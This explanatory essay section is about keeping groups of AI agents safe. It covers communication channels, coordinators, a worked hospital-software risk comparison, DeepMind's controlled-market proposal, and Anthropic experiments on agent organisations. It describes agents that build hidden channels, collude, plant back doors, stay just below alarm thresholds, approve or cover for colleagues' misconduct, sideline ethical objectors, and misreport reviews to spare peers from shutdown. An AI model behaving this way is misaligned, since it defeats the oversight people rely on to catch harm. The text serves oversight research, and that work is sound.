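Forbidding all communication prevents open collusion only if the ban works. Google DeepMind researchers who studied cheating agents argue, as The Indian Express reports, that agents without a legitimate channel will build hidden ones. They recommend channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored". Their experiment gives some support both to providing channels and to banning them, because the open channels also spread the cheating. A developer that can truly isolate its agents may be better off doing so, but otherwise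 it should at least provide a channel that people can read.

The developer can also route messages through a coordinator. In experiments with teams of agents, Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work that errors caused. By this measure, teams multiplied errors by 17.2 when the agents worked separately and nothing checked their results, and by 4.4 when they had a coordinator. But the teams' share of failed tasks was only 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. A coordinator also nearly quadrupled token use, and a misaligned coordinator could misdirect all the other agents.

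If any member can stop the work, one honest objector can prevent a disaster, but one misaligned or mistaken member can also block everything. Requiring a majority to stop the work lets it run more smoothly but leaves a lone objector powerless. The developer could let any member pause a risky action and have people decide whether it resumes. People should also decide on shutdowns. Fortune reports that an AI managing other agents may not assess them accurately if it thinks a poor review could get them shut down.

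### One system or ten for a hospital-software company

The hospital-software company can train either one large system or ten members, each with a tenth of the large system's parameters. The ten together cost the same to train and run as the large system. All the figures in this example are invented except one loss, which comes from an experiment.

The company needs to check thousands of small programs, which takes ten steps per program, and rebuild its patient-records system, which takes 100 steps that each depend on the last. The large system gets 99.5% of steps right and a member gets 99% right. One wrong step ruins the check of that program or the whole rebuild. The company will accept 85% success on the program checks and 50% on the rebuild.

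| Job | Success needed | One large system | Ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a small program | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Rebuild the records system | 50% | 61% | 22% |

The members can divide the small programs, and each member is capable enough for the work. On the records system, one member alone would succeed 37% of the time. Passing the job between members lowers that rate, and the table assumes a further loss of 39%, the smallest that Kim and colleagues found for teams planning in Minecraft. The group can't do this job well enough, so there is no comparison to make for the records system.

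For the small programs, the company turns to the harm, which is a back door in released software. Each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned large system succeeds half the time, which makes its risk 5%. A misaligned member that can release programs alone succeeds one time in five. If a release takes several members, enough misaligned ones working together succeed half the time, and honest approvers catch every back door. The group's risk is then:

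| Members needed for a release | Independent faults | Half the risk shared | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 5% |
| 6 | 0.007% | 2.5% | 5% |

Whether the group is safer than the large system depends on how many members a release requires. If one is enough, the group's risk is higher than the large system's 5%, whatever faults the members share. If it takes three, the group is safer unless its members are copies of each other. If it takes six, the group is far safer when members share none of their risk, but when they share half of it, the company only halves its risk.

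The group's risk also depends on how carefully the approvers check. With half the risk shared and three members needed for a release, the group's risk is 3.1%. If each honest approver let half of all back doors through, the risk would rise to about 5.5%, and the large system would be safer. The company can test the approvers with planted back doors before it decides.

It would also be unfair to let only the group have approvers. The company could have two small systems from another developer approve the large system's programs. If each of them let half of its back doors through, the large system's risk would fall from 5% to 1.3% (5% × 0.5²), well below the group's. If the large system hid its work so well that each let nine in ten through, the risk would be 4.1%, still above the 3.1% of a group with perfect approvers. (This leaves out the chance that the outside approvers are misaligned themselves.)

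For the small programs, the company should choose the ten members if they reliably catch one another's back doors and small systems can't catch the large system's back doors. For the records system, the company must either use the large system with outside approvers or leave the job undone.

### Proposals for organising a group

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper from researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out the most detailed plan. It addresses the patchwork of less capable agents described earlier, which might together become generally intelligent. One reason to expect such a patchwork is that a leading model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and connect them. The network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because no single agent would have changed.

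The plan would place the agents in a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The rules would include:

- a permanent identity for every agent, tied to a legal owner
- a reputation that determines what work an agent may take on
- a bond that an agent loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently
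- a record of transactions that no agent can alter, so that auditors can trace a harm to its source
- automatic brakes that slow down or halt trading when activity looks abnormal

These rules have limits. If an agent has a one in five chance of being caught, a $1,000 bond deters only misconduct worth less than $200 to it, and no bond deters an agent that doesn't mind losing money. The paper warns that safe agents may lose business to cheaper ones that skip the checks, and suggests certificates that let safe agents charge more. It also warns that clever agents will stay just below any fixed alarm level, and suggests using levels that the agents don't know.

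The four layers also need to be unlikely to fail together. If each one independently misses 20% of dangers, only 0.16% get past all four, but a weakness shared by all four would undo most of that protection. *Distributional AGI Safety* reports no trial of the market, and it acknowledges that many of its measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice".

Companies and hospitals offer another model. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) draw on research into human organisations. They point out that an agent doesn't need to be as capable if it can hand work to specialists, and they expect less capable agents to be less prone to misaligned behaviour. They also recommend habits from organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as constantly looking for small failures and letting expertise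 outrank seniority in a crisis. For agents that write software, this could mean giving the largest reward only when the whole program runs, and having several agents examine its critical parts. Xian and colleagues warn that AI agents keep to their roles less consistently than people do. They argue for their approach but don't test it in an experiment.

An experiment by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them from Anthropic, gives reason for caution about relying on a division of work among agents for safety. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave 12 business tasks both to single agents and to organisations of agents running the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents advised clients whose goals invited misconduct, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations' plans were better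 for business but less ethical. Human raters, who didn't know which kind of system had written each plan, scored 74 of the plans for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisations' plans averaged 0.38 and the single agents' plans 0.72.

The division of labour was part of the cause. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did not. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the organisation, with three to 16 agents, and neither size nor structure made much difference. Simple reviews didn't close the gap either.

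The choice of model mattered more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap in the consulting tasks fell from 0.48 to 0.05, but it stayed at 0.14 in a task about recommending news articles, where false stories attracted more readers. GPT models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organisation. A developer should therefore test its own model in the organisation it plans to use, because neither a good model nor a sensible structure guarantees ethical behaviour.

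In his August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson similarly concludes that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. He also concludes that many agents may go wrong in the same situation at once, that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious aims, and that measures against collusion may encourage conflict. For example, agents rewarded for their own contribution to a joint task have less reason to collude but more reason to hide their work from other agents or claim credit for what those agents did. He relies mainly on real incidents, which show that such failures happen but don't test his remedies.

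The case for open channels has more direct support from DeepMind's experiment. But to test the advice fully, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without an open channel.

### Signs that a division is failing

A group that passed its tests can still go wrong later, as its members learn from one another or take on new work. Four signs deserve regular checks:

| Sign | How to look for it |
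|---|---|
| Members make identical errors | Plant faults in the work and compare which ones each member misses |
| Dissent dies out | Record each member's judgement before discussion and see whether objections survive |
| Members cover for one another | Plant a colleague's misconduct and compare the members' reports with an outside model's |
| The group does what no member had clearance to do | Compare the combined record of actions with the permissions of each member |

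Identical errors can be hard to spot because they look like agreement. If three members miss the same fault in a program and all approve it, the record shows a unanimous vote. Only faults that the developer planted, or a checker from a different family, will reveal the problem.

Some agents in a group may still disagree with a plan even when the record shows no dissent. In the consulting tasks, when agents emailed ethical concerns to their colleagues, the colleagues ignored the emails and left those agents out of later ones, so the final plan contained no trace of the disagreement. A developer could guard against this by sending every objection straight to a person and by investigating any sudden fall in objections.

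Members can cover for one another without conspiring. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a strategy that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system, yet approved the strategy without mentioning the difference. More generally, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own work. An approval rate close to 100% is therefore a bad sign unless planted faults show that the reviewers reject bad work.

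For the last sign, the developer has to watch the group as a whole. Anderson cites research showing that monitors that examine each agent separately can miss a harmful task that the agents divide among themselves. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. A developer that chose small members for safety should take these signs seriously even if the group has done nothing wrong, because the original reason for thinking the group was safe may no longer hold.

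When one of the signs appears, the developer should remove the reward for the bad behaviour rather than train the members until the sign goes away. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding an AI grader will only teach the agents to do it more subtly. The developer should also keep some of its checks out of training, so that at least those still measure what the members do.
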